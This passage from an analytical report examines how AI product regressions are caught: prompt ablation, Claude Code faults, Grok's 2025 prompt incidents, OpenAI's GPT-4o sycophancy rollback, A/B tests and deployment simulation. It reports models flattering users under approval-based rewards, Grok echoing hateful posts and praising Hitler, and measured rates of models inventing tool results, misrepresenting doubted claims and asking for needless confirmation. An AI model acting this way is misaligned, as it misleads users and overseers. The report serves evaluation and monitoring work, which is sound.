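If the success rate is 77% with the full prompt and 80% without the line, $\Delta_i$ is 3 points, and the line probably does harm. A negative value means the line helps.

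The cost grows with the length of the prompt. In the earlier example of paired tests, detecting a fall from 80% to 77% took about 1,040 tasks. Ablating a 40-line prompt one line at a time means testing 41 versions, including the complete prompt, which takes about 43,000 runs. At $2 to $3 each, that is $85,000 to $128,000 for one model. Comparing 40 lines also requires a stricter significance threshold, which roughly doubles the number of runs.

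Engineers can save most of this by testing only the lines that have changed since the last good version. To find the line at fault, they can remove half of the lines, see whether the score recovers, and continue with the half that contains the fault. This finds one bad line among 40 in about six rounds, but only if a single line is responsible and removing the others doesn't itself damage the product.

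Removing lines one at a time can also give the wrong answer when lines interact. The table shows success rates for two invented cases. Line A limits message length, and line B discourages the agent from explaining its plans.

| Prompt | Either line does the damage alone | The lines do damage only together |
|---|---|---|
| Both lines | 77% | 77% |
| Without A | 77% | 80% |
| Without B | 77% | 80% |
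| Without A or B | 80% | 80% |

In the first case, removing either line leaves the score at 77%, so both lines wrongly appear harmless. In the second, ablation does reveal the problem, but testing each line before its release would not have, because each is harmless without the other. Anthropic says that its length limit hurt quality "in combination with other prompt changes", which resembles the second case. Testing every pair of lines in a 40-line prompt would require another 780 versions. A precaution that takes fewer tests is to compare the complete new prompt with the complete old one before every release, and to use ablation only if the score falls.

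### Anthropic's new safeguards

Anthropic promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. This is the best supported of its remedies, since a broader evaluation revealed the harm from the length limit. The evaluations still need enough tasks to detect a drop of 3%. The company will also restrict instructions written for one model to that model, which would have spared users of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 the length limit.

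Changes that might reduce intelligence will also have soak periods, in which they stay in limited use for a set time before full release. A soak period helps only if the measurements taken during it can detect the regression. The length limit had already gone through weeks of internal testing, and more weeks of the same evaluations would probably have made no difference.

Gradual rollout would have helped more with the caching bug, because customers still on the old version would have served as a comparison. In a resumed session with 20 further requests, the intended design would miss the cache once, while the faulty one could miss it 20 times. A difference that large would show up in a few sessions, without anyone grading a reply. But the engineers would have had to analyze resumed sessions separately, or the many healthy sessions would have diluted the effect.

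More of Anthropic's staff will use the exact public build. That removes one difference between employees and customers, but it wouldn't have been enough to expose the caching bug. The message-queuing experiment ran on the servers, so it could have included employees whichever build they installed, and the display change hid the bug on public builds too. Staff would also need to use ordinary customer accounts and regularly resume old sessions.

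Anthropic reports testing its automated Code Review tool on past changes, giving it the faulty code and the other repositories needed to understand that code. The tool found the caching bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but it is only one bug, and Anthropic already knew about it. The company does not report how often the tool raises false alarms on sound code. Opus 4.7 also came out three weeks after the bug shipped, so customers could not have used it to review the change at the time. Code review also offers little protection against a lower default or a badly chosen instruction, because in both cases the code works as intended.

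Small harness faults may be fairly common. In January 2026 Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, wrote on Hacker News that Anthropic had introduced one on January 26 and rolled it back two days later. Users have reported two more problems since the April postmortem, according to InfoQ. One user found length instructions still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. Others said that Claude Code passed parts of their work to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in detailed logs. Anthropic has confirmed neither report. An end-to-end test could check for both problems by recording the full prompt and the name of the model that produced each reply.

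### Grok's prompt faults

The chatbot Grok, which xAI runs on Elon Musk's social network X, had several more conspicuous faults in 2025. This table gives xAI's own explanations.

| Date | What Grok did | xAI's explanation | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Ignored sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | An employee changed the prompt without asking | Users |
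| May 14 | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated replies | An unauthorized change to the prompt | Users and a reporter |
| July 7–8 | Posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler | An update that brought back old instructions | xAI, by its own account, while the replies were public |
| Mid-July | Searched the web for its surname and for Musk's opinions | The model's own reasoning and search results | xAI, by its own account |

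eWeek reports that a user discovered the change in February by asking Grok to print its instructions. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that code reviewers had missed it. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes him as saying that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out and that "the system is working as it should". But customers had done the checking. A small set of test questions before release would have caught the fault only if one had concerned misinformation about Musk or Trump.

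The May fault should have been much easier to catch. According to xAI's statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone bypassed the company's review process and changed the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. A program that compares the prompt in use with the last approved version could have raised an alarm within minutes. Asking Grok ordinary questions would also have exposed the fault. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes Grok bringing up South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and a picture of a dog. If it did so in one reply out of five, 14 unrelated questions would have given a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

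The behavior stopped within hours, but Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI took more than a day to explain it. The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

Less than eight weeks later, these measures failed to prevent the worst of the four incidents. According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. on July 7 added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt, which remained in use for 16 hours. xAI's engineers used ablation to identify three harmful lines, which encouraged Grok to offend people who are politically correct, match the tone of the post it was answering, and reply in an engaging, humanlike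 way. By xAI's account, while these lines were in its prompt, Grok echoed hateful posts in the thread it was replying to.

Willison found that the line about offending people was missing from the published history of Grok's prompts, and he called xAI's manual process for updating that history inadequate. Comparing the published file with the approved one would therefore have revealed nothing wrong. The check has to examine the complete text sent to the model, after the software has assembled it. A test of Grok's replies would have needed threads that already contained extremist posts, since neutral questions might well have received normal answers.

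The old instructions may not have been the whole cause. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the July 4 weekend xAI had deliberately added a published instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. xAI removed that instruction on July 8, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). On July 12, Musk gave another explanation in a post reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). He said he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that the underlying model had absorbed "too much garbage". xAI could have tested these explanations by running the same threads with each set of instructions alone and with neither, but it has published no such results.

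A few days later, xAI found a fault that no check on prompt changes would have caught. When users asked Grok 4, its newest model, for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral joke in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI added instructions to rely on independent analysis and to distrust outside sources about Grok's identity (Willison, 2025). The answer about the surname depended on what was on the web that week, so a test with stored search results from June would have passed. Products that use live search therefore need regular tests with the search tool on, even when the provider has changed nothing.

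## A/B tests, expert judgment and the GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

An A/B test measures how real users respond to an update in their ordinary use of the product, whereas the tests described so far use prompts chosen by the tester. An A/B test therefore covers requests that no tester would have thought of, but it records only how users rate the replies and what they do next. In April 2025, an A/B test at OpenAI favored an update to GPT-4o that the company had to withdraw days after release.

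### How an A/B test works

In an A/B test, software randomly assigns each user to the current version of the model (A) or the new one (B) for the whole test. One common method uses a fixed hash function to convert each account number to a number from 0 to 99, and gives version B to the accounts that get a 0. Assigning accounts instead of single messages gives each person a consistent model to judge, and lets the test measure users' behavior, such as whether they come back the next day.

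A user counts as exposed after receiving at least one reply from the assigned version. The analysis excludes everyone else, because including people who never saw the update would dilute its measured effect.

For an outcome $Y$, such as returning the next day, the estimated effect of the update is the difference between the two groups' averages:

$$\hat\tau = \bar Y_B - \bar Y_A.$$

An A/B test assigns users to versions at random, so both groups bring nearly the same mix of tasks on the same days, and a change in the tasks can't be mistaken for a change in the system.

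This protection applies to people but not to their conversations. If version B encourages users to talk about their feelings, its conversations will cover different subjects from version A's. A difference in the average rating per conversation would then reflect both the quality of the replies and the choice of subject.

Each outcome that OpenAI compares has a weakness. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come only from users who choose to give them. Suppose users of version A give 800 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down, and an equal number of users of version B give 1,000 and 200. The approval rate rises from 80% to 83%, although the number of thumbs down is the same. Users may have given the extra thumbs up for better answers or for more compliments.

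In a side-by-side comparison, the user sees two replies to the same message and picks one. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT showed millions of these comparisons a day and that staff followed a metric called the "win rate". Using the same message for both replies removes differences in the tasks. But a win rate of 55% could mean that everyone slightly prefers the new version, or that a tenth of users always choose it and the rest have no preference ($0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$). The user also judges only one reply from each version, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of a hundred similar replies.

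Return visits can be measured without anyone rating a response, but people may come back because the model solved their problem, because it failed and they have to ask again, or because they enjoy talking to it.

### Canary releases without a control group

A canary release also sends a small share of traffic to a new version, but Google's definition does not require random assignment. If engineers choose the users at random and compare them with other users over the same period, the canary release is a small A/B test. The canary group may instead be one data center, one country or the company's own staff, and its users may differ from everyone else in ways that hide a regression or look like one.

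Comparing the group with its own past has a similar problem. Suppose users normally approve of 85% of rated replies on weekdays and 88% at weekends, and an update released on a Friday lowers approval by 2 points. Approval that weekend will be 86%, which looks like an improvement on the days before the release. A fault that makes half of all requests crash stands out despite this variation, but a small change in the tone of the replies does not.

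An A/B test loses its control group once everyone has the new version. OpenAI's April update to GPT-4o reached all users on a Friday, and the company spent the weekend watching how they responded.

### How the April update became sycophantic

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after its launch in May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small changes to the training process separately and then combined them in a single model. In its longer post on the incident, dated May 2, OpenAI described two stages of training. The model first learns from examples of ideal responses. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it writes replies to prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include correctness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the reply.

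The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

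A simplified example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Let the total reward be

$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{users}},$$

where $w$ is the weight on user approval. An honest reply to someone's poor business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply earns more as long as $w$ is below one third. Suppose two separate changes each shift a weight of 0.2 towards user approval. With either change alone, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With both, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

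According to the Journal report that Low reproduces, OpenAI had trained even the original GPT-4o on users' choices in side-by-side comparisons, an approach that staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but one did far better than expected when OpenAI entered it anonymously in LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers. Some staff warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates.

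### What the checks showed before launch

OpenAI had several opportunities to notice the problem before releasing the update.

| Check | What it examined | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, but with no test for sycophancy |
| Expert spot checks | How the model feels to experienced model designers in conversation | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
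| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide | Not designed to detect flattery |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

The people who do OpenAI's spot checks, which the company calls "vibe checks", know the Model Spec well and spend a lot of time talking to each new model. The checks are meant to catch problems that the automated tests and A/B tests miss, and in this case they apparently did. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few experts had a vague objection. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and on May 2 it called this the wrong decision.

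Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting the evaluations and A/B tests overrule the experts' vibe checks. The lack of a sycophancy test was at least as important, because without one the experts had only their impressions, and no measurements, to weigh against those results.

### From April 24 to the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It spent the next two days monitoring early use and feedback, and by April 27, about three days after the release began, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended.

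Late that night engineers changed the system prompt as a quick fix to reduce the flattery. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later acknowledged that a system prompt affects a model's replies less than further training does. On Monday, April 28, the company began returning ChatGPT to the previous version, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Fortune reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped paying users would have it later that day.

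### The New York Times account

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which describes the decision in more detail. In its account, engineers created many candidate updates and A/B tested the handful with the highest intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the replies of one candidate, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly.

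The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the fault. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

Both statements could be literally true if the discussion in the channel never became a formal finding in the launch review. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The remedy depends on how specific the testers' concerns were. If they had only a vague unease, OpenAI needed a way to make it specific. If they had already named the fault, the weak point was the rule for deciding whose evidence counted. The published evidence does not settle this, but three employees' specific memories of the channel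 are hard to dismiss.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that OpenAI rolled back to GG, a version from late March that was itself one of the "last couple of" updates Altman had called too sycophantic. The company did not go back further because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. An A/B test is similarly limited by its baseline, because it shows only whether the new version is better or worse than the current one. If the current version already flatters people, a new version that flatters them equally will show no difference.

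### Why approval did not mean improvement

Anyone who concludes that the update was an improvement because users liked it in the test assumes that ratings show what users approve of, that users approve of what benefits them, that a short trial predicts the effects of long use, and that an average would reveal serious harm to a few people.

The assumption about ratings probably held, because users also returned more often with HH, and return visits don't depend on who chooses to rate a reply. The public complaints after the launch don't contradict this, since they came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and a minority can strongly dislike a version that does better on average.

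However, users approved of responses that did not benefit them, and several experiments show how this can happen. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026; preprint October 2025) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom members of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either supported that person's behavior or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that either affirmed their actions or did not.

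Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice. They also rated themselves more in the right, by 25% in the live chats and by 43% and 62% in the imagined disputes. Their willingness to apologize or repair the relationship was 10% to 28% lower. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a non-sycophantic reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. An A/B test would have recorded the higher ratings and the intention to return, but not the lower rate of apology.

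These experiments compare approval with disapproval, so they cannot show whether users prefer flattery to a neutral reply. The evidence of harm is also stronger for the imagined disputes than for the live chats. Outsiders had judged the person in the imagined disputes to be wrong, but some people who discussed their own conflicts in the live chats may have been right not to apologize.

In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabeled and in random order. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, well above the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging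 one more often praised the objectivity of its advice.

Making a model more sycophantic does not always improve its ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different system prompts and had about 200 people discuss policy questions with it. Another 198 used it for feedback on their emails. Participants rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the version with no added instructions. They found a version told to put accuracy before agreement less respectful and less satisfying, although it was far better at keeping to correct answers when a user pushed back. Its accuracy under pressure was 81.9%, compared with 59.6% for the version with no added instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one.

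With about 50 people per version, the studies could easily have missed a modest preference for the sycophantic versions. A simple comparison of two groups of 50 has at least 80% power only for differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or more. Even so, the result suggests a second way an A/B test can mislead. The ordinary model already agreed with users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, and people seemed to be used to that, so a company that tries to correct such a model may see its ratings fall.

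In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less effusively agreeable. Users complained so much about the colder tone that Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, the Journal reported. OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o again on February 13, 2026. By then only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to Fortune (2026), but they protested too, partly because the newer model seemed cold.

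### How picking the winner favors flattery

Choosing the best-rated of several candidates makes the problem worse. Suppose a candidate's rating is the sum of its real benefit to users, $B$, and the appeal of its flattery, $F$. If the two vary independently across candidates and follow normal distributions, the share of the winner's lead that comes from flattery is on average

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(F)}{\operatorname{Var}(B) + \operatorname{Var}(F)}.$$

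When benefit $B$ and flattery $F$ have equal variance, flattery accounts for half of the winner's lead. OpenAI had already selected the candidates with the best intelligence scores, which probably made them more alike in benefit. If that selection cut the variance of $B$ to a quarter of the variance of $F$, flattery would account for 80% of the lead.

The A/B test was also too similar to the training. Part of the training rewarded the model for replies that users were likely to rate highly, and the test then checked whether users rated its replies highly. A good result showed that the training had worked, but not whether it had the right goal.

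### Longer trials and rare harms

In its first post, OpenAI explained that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to collect and use feedback in a way that gave much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help if people tired of flattery over time. Some may well have tired of HH, which praised them extravagantly, but more moderate sycophancy seems to keep its appeal.

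The longest study by Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 participants. Some had no chatbot, and the others discussed personal matters every other day for three weeks with a chatbot that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. The sycophantic group kept rating their conversations as more helpful than the other chatbot groups did, and felt increasingly understood. But they ended up less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. Still, no measure of satisfaction with the chatbot would have revealed it, so a longer A/B test with the same metrics might have favored HH just as strongly.

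Serious harm to a few people also barely changes an average. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. This doesn't mean the chatbot caused those signs, and OpenAI maintains that its causal role is still unclear. But if an update doubled this share to 0.14%, and every additional person affected switched from approving to disapproving of the model, the approval rate would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. Some of them might even approve of the model more, since people may welcome a model that confirms their delusions.

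A test that counted the cases directly would need about 34,000 users in each group to detect the doubling with 80% power. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users and could easily have run one. But in the spring of 2025, its investigators were looking for fraud, influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

### Guardrail metrics

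A guardrail metric is an outcome that must not get worse by more than a set amount, however much the main metrics improve. As a guardrail in an A/B test of a chatbot, the company could sample one random chatbot reply per user and have a grader mark whether it is sycophantic. This measurement doesn't use users' ratings, so flattery can't improve it.

The decision rule matters as much as the metric. A company that stops a release only when a guardrail gets significantly worse will approve harmful updates whenever its test is too small. It is safer to require evidence that any harm is below a limit $m$. If $\hat\delta$ is the measured increase in sycophantic replies and $SE$ is its standard error, the update passes only if

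$$\hat\delta + 1.645 \times SE < m.$$

The left-hand side is an upper limit that the true increase exceeds in only 5% of tests. Suppose the share of sycophantic replies rises from 10% to 10.5%, and the company will accept an increase of up to 1 point. With 5,000 users in each group, the standard error is 0.6 points. The increase is not statistically significant, but the upper limit is 1.5 points, so the update fails. With 50,000 users in each group and the same shares, the upper limit falls to about 0.8 points and the update passes.

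OpenAI had no such guardrail because it had no deployment test for sycophancy. A company can add a guardrail only for a harm it has thought of, though some general measures may help with others. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the participants who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes, since unhappy people may seek out a chatbot, but it suggests that a rise in very long daily use deserves investigation, even if it looks like a success on a dashboard of daily active users.

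### Long-run holdout groups

A holdout group is a small random group of users who keep the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one, so that engineers still have a control group after a full rollout. When OpenAI completed the April rollout, a holdout of 1% of its 500 million weekly users would have been five million people. Engineers could have compared the two groups over that first weekend without changes in weekend usage biasing the results, since both groups would have been measured on the same days.

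Holding out users for several months would also reveal changes that accumulate. If each of five updates raises the share of sycophantic replies by 0.8 points, each could pass a guardrail of 1 point in a large enough test. The share would then be 4 points lower for users still on the original version than for everyone else. This comparison might have been more useful for GG than for HH, because HH lasted only a few days while GG remained the default after the rollback.

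To maintain a holdout group, the company must keep running an old model and withhold real improvements from some users. It may also have to end the holdout early if the old model has faults of its own. If the company compares the groups only by ratings and return visits, it will repeat the mistake of the original test, even with months of data. Ibrahim and colleagues found a difference because they asked people about their lives away from the chatbot. The company could send similar surveys to samples of both groups.

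### Letting expert doubts block a launch

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems such as deception, unreliability and personality faults as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. This rule would have blocked the launch of HH in April.

Experts also make mistakes, and OpenAI has published no figures on how often its testers object to an update that turns out to be harmless. The April case became well known because the testers were right, and a company has little reason to write about a launch that went well despite their doubts. A model can also feel off without being harmful. Many users had that impression of GPT-5, which psychiatrists at Stanford University found better than GPT-4o at recognizing mental health problems.

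Suppose 10 of 100 updates are harmful, and testers object to 8 of those and to 27 of the 90 harmless ones. Only 8 of their 35 objections, or 23%, are correct. Always following their advice would prevent 8 harmful launches and cause 27 needless delays. This is worthwhile if a harmful launch does more than about 3.4 times as much damage as a needless delay. For a product as widely used as ChatGPT, that seems likely, provided the delays are short.

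Estimating the real rates from launches alone would take years. Even if testers raised no false alarms on five harmless updates, their true false-alarm rate could be as high as 45% ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$). A company could learn faster by asking testers to record a verdict on every candidate model, including the many it never releases, and later checking those verdicts against a thorough evaluation. The evaluation has to include the candidates testers rejected, because otherwise the company can't tell which of them would have been harmless.

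Testers can also make a vague doubt more precise before anyone has to act on it. In a blind comparison, each tester talks to the old and new versions without knowing which is which, then picks the one that flatters more. If nine or more out of ten pick the new version, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce that result only about 1% of the time. Their examples can then be used as prompts in a scored test. This might have taken a few days for HH, and Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. The best response to an expert's doubt is therefore to pause the launch while someone tests it, and to block the launch permanently only if the test confirms the fault or nobody can devise a test.

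OpenAI also proposed an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try some updates before launch and comment on them. Their comments can describe a specific fault, which a thumbs-down can't. But volunteers may be unusually enthusiastic, and without a random control group their ratings would be a poor substitute for an A/B test.

### What OpenAI did afterwards

The best documented change is that OpenAI added a measure of sycophancy to its A/B tests, which had lacked one in April. In early A/B tests of GPT-5, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users, based on a random sample of replies. OpenAI also scored GPT-5's replies to conversations resembling real use for sycophancy, and used that score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o.

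OpenAI reported these figures itself and gave only the relative change in live traffic, not how common sycophancy was before or after. Using the score in training also creates a risk like the one in April, because a model rewarded for a low score may learn to avoid the flattery that the grader recognizes and keep subtler kinds. The agreement between the offline and live results doesn't rule this out if both used similar graders.

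On October 3, 2025, OpenAI released a smaller update to ChatGPT's default model to improve its responses to people in distress, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. OpenAI also introduced new evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance, and compared the new model with the August version. This fits OpenAI's promise to describe even subtle updates more fully, although the addendum appeared 24 days after the release. Public reports still depend mostly on tests before launch. In the GPT-5.5 system card, from April 2026, OpenAI noted that results in its system cards come from offline evaluations unless it says otherwise.

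The promise to let qualitative doubts block a launch is much harder to verify, because the public may never hear about a postponed launch. In December 2025, according to the Journal report, executives overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it. The report doesn't mention doubts about the model's behavior, so this isn't evidence of a broken promise, but it shows that pressure to release on time remained strong.

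There was similar pressure to use more user feedback. OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep these signals from having too much influence, and that it balanced them with expert review and extensive testing. In October 2025, however, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Altman's own memo in December called for "better use of user signals" and cited topping the LM Arena ranking as an example of what OpenAI should achieve.

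## Measuring dispositions in real conversations

OpenAI could not add sycophancy to its A/B tests until it had a way to count it. To measure a disposition, a team needs a written definition, a set of prompts or conversations in which the behavior could occur, and a grader that applies the definition to every reply. The behavior's rate is the share of replies that meet the definition. The grader is usually an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's replies, because having people read thousands of replies would be too slow and expensive.

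The definition has to be narrow enough for two careful readers to agree on most replies. "Too friendly" would be too vague, but "praises the user's work without mentioning a serious flaw in it" would probably be specific enough.

### One sycophancy item

A common way to test for sycophancy is to ask the same question with and without the user's opinion. Suppose the question is whether people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon with the naked eye, which they can't. The tester asks it 100 times in a neutral form and gets 4 wrong answers. The tester then adds "I'm fairly sure they can", asks another 100 times, and gets 31 wrong answers. The score for this item is

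$$s = P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{user states the wrong view}) - P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{no view}) = 0.31 - 0.04 = 0.27.$$

The standard error is 5 points, so a shift of 27 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The subtraction is necessary because a model that has the fact wrong would also agree with the user. Averaging over several hundred questions gives a score for the model that the team can compare between versions.

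For questions of taste or politics, which have no wrong answer, the tester states opposite opinions in separate conversations and measures how much the model's reply differs between them.

These items measure only agreement with a stated view. GPT-4o also flattered users with extravagant praise, and measuring that requires a different item. The tester could submit the same mediocre business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and have a judge score the praise in each reply.

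### Classifying live replies

A provider can also run the judge on a random sample of the replies that users receive. Measuring a common disposition this way takes little data. To detect a rise in sycophantic replies from 10% to 12% with 80% power, a team has to grade about 3,800 replies from each version. A service as large as ChatGPT produces that many almost at once, so the detection lag depends mainly on how quickly the judge grades them and how soon someone looks at the result.

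It is harder to say what caused a rise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked the weekly rates of various kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT. For the typical category, the rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from changes to the system prompt during the same weeks, and some from changes in what users asked. Live classification therefore measures what users received, but it can't separate a change in the system from a change in the tasks.

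### Answering old conversations with a new model

Resampling holds the tasks fixed. The team takes a past conversation, removes the model's last reply, and has a candidate model answer instead. OpenAI's researchers call this deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues describe the procedure in five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, keeping everything up to that message and deleting what followed.
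2. Generate the next reply with the candidate model.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has yet defined.
4. Fix a grading prompt for every category, old and new, and measure how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, employees, business accounts, the API, Codex and any conversation with a file attached. Software removed account identifiers and identifying information before anyone used the conversations, and the paper reports only totals and rates. The forecasts therefore describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic, and that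 part excludes the file attachments people often use for serious work.

Copies of GPT-5 Thinking graded only the final reply, using 20 written definitions. Eleven cover forbidden or sensitive content, such as hate, help with violence, and encouraging unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot. Nine cover awareness of being tested and misaligned behavior, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sycophancy is not among the 20. The closest categories are emotional reliance and reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs.

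### How good the forecasts were

For comparison, the team used OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" evaluations, which consist of real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI warns that error rates on such prompts do not represent average traffic. The rates might still show whether a new model is better or worse than the last.

Deployment simulation predicted the direction of changes better than the Challenging Prompts did. Nine content categories over three releases gave 27 comparisons, 13 of which involved a real change by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the Challenging Prompts predicted 7. Three of the prompts' six failures were ties on extremism, where no model gave an unsafe reply, so a larger set of prompts might have narrowed the gap.

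The forecast for GPT-5.4 was the strictest test because the team fixed its predictions before looking at the results. The table shows rates for six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in service | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
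| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning doubts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast of a threefold rise in false claims about tools is impressive, but it came too late for OpenAI to act on before release. The team improved its simulation after GPT-5.4 was released and finalized these predictions on April 20, 2026. Across three releases and all 20 categories, the logarithms of the predicted and observed rates correlated at 0.91. This makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others in every version. The previous version's rates would probably correlate well with the new version's too.

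The team's main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the simple guess that nothing would change from GPT-5.2. The results did not support this. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. However, a guess of no change is bound to do badly where the change was large, and nobody knows in advance which categories those will be.

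The test of a second hypothesis, that the simulation would outperform rates estimated from the Challenging Prompts, gave p = 0.047. After seeing the results, the team had corrected an error in those estimates. The correction made the prompts look better, and the team does not count the test as confirmation.

### Where prediction failed

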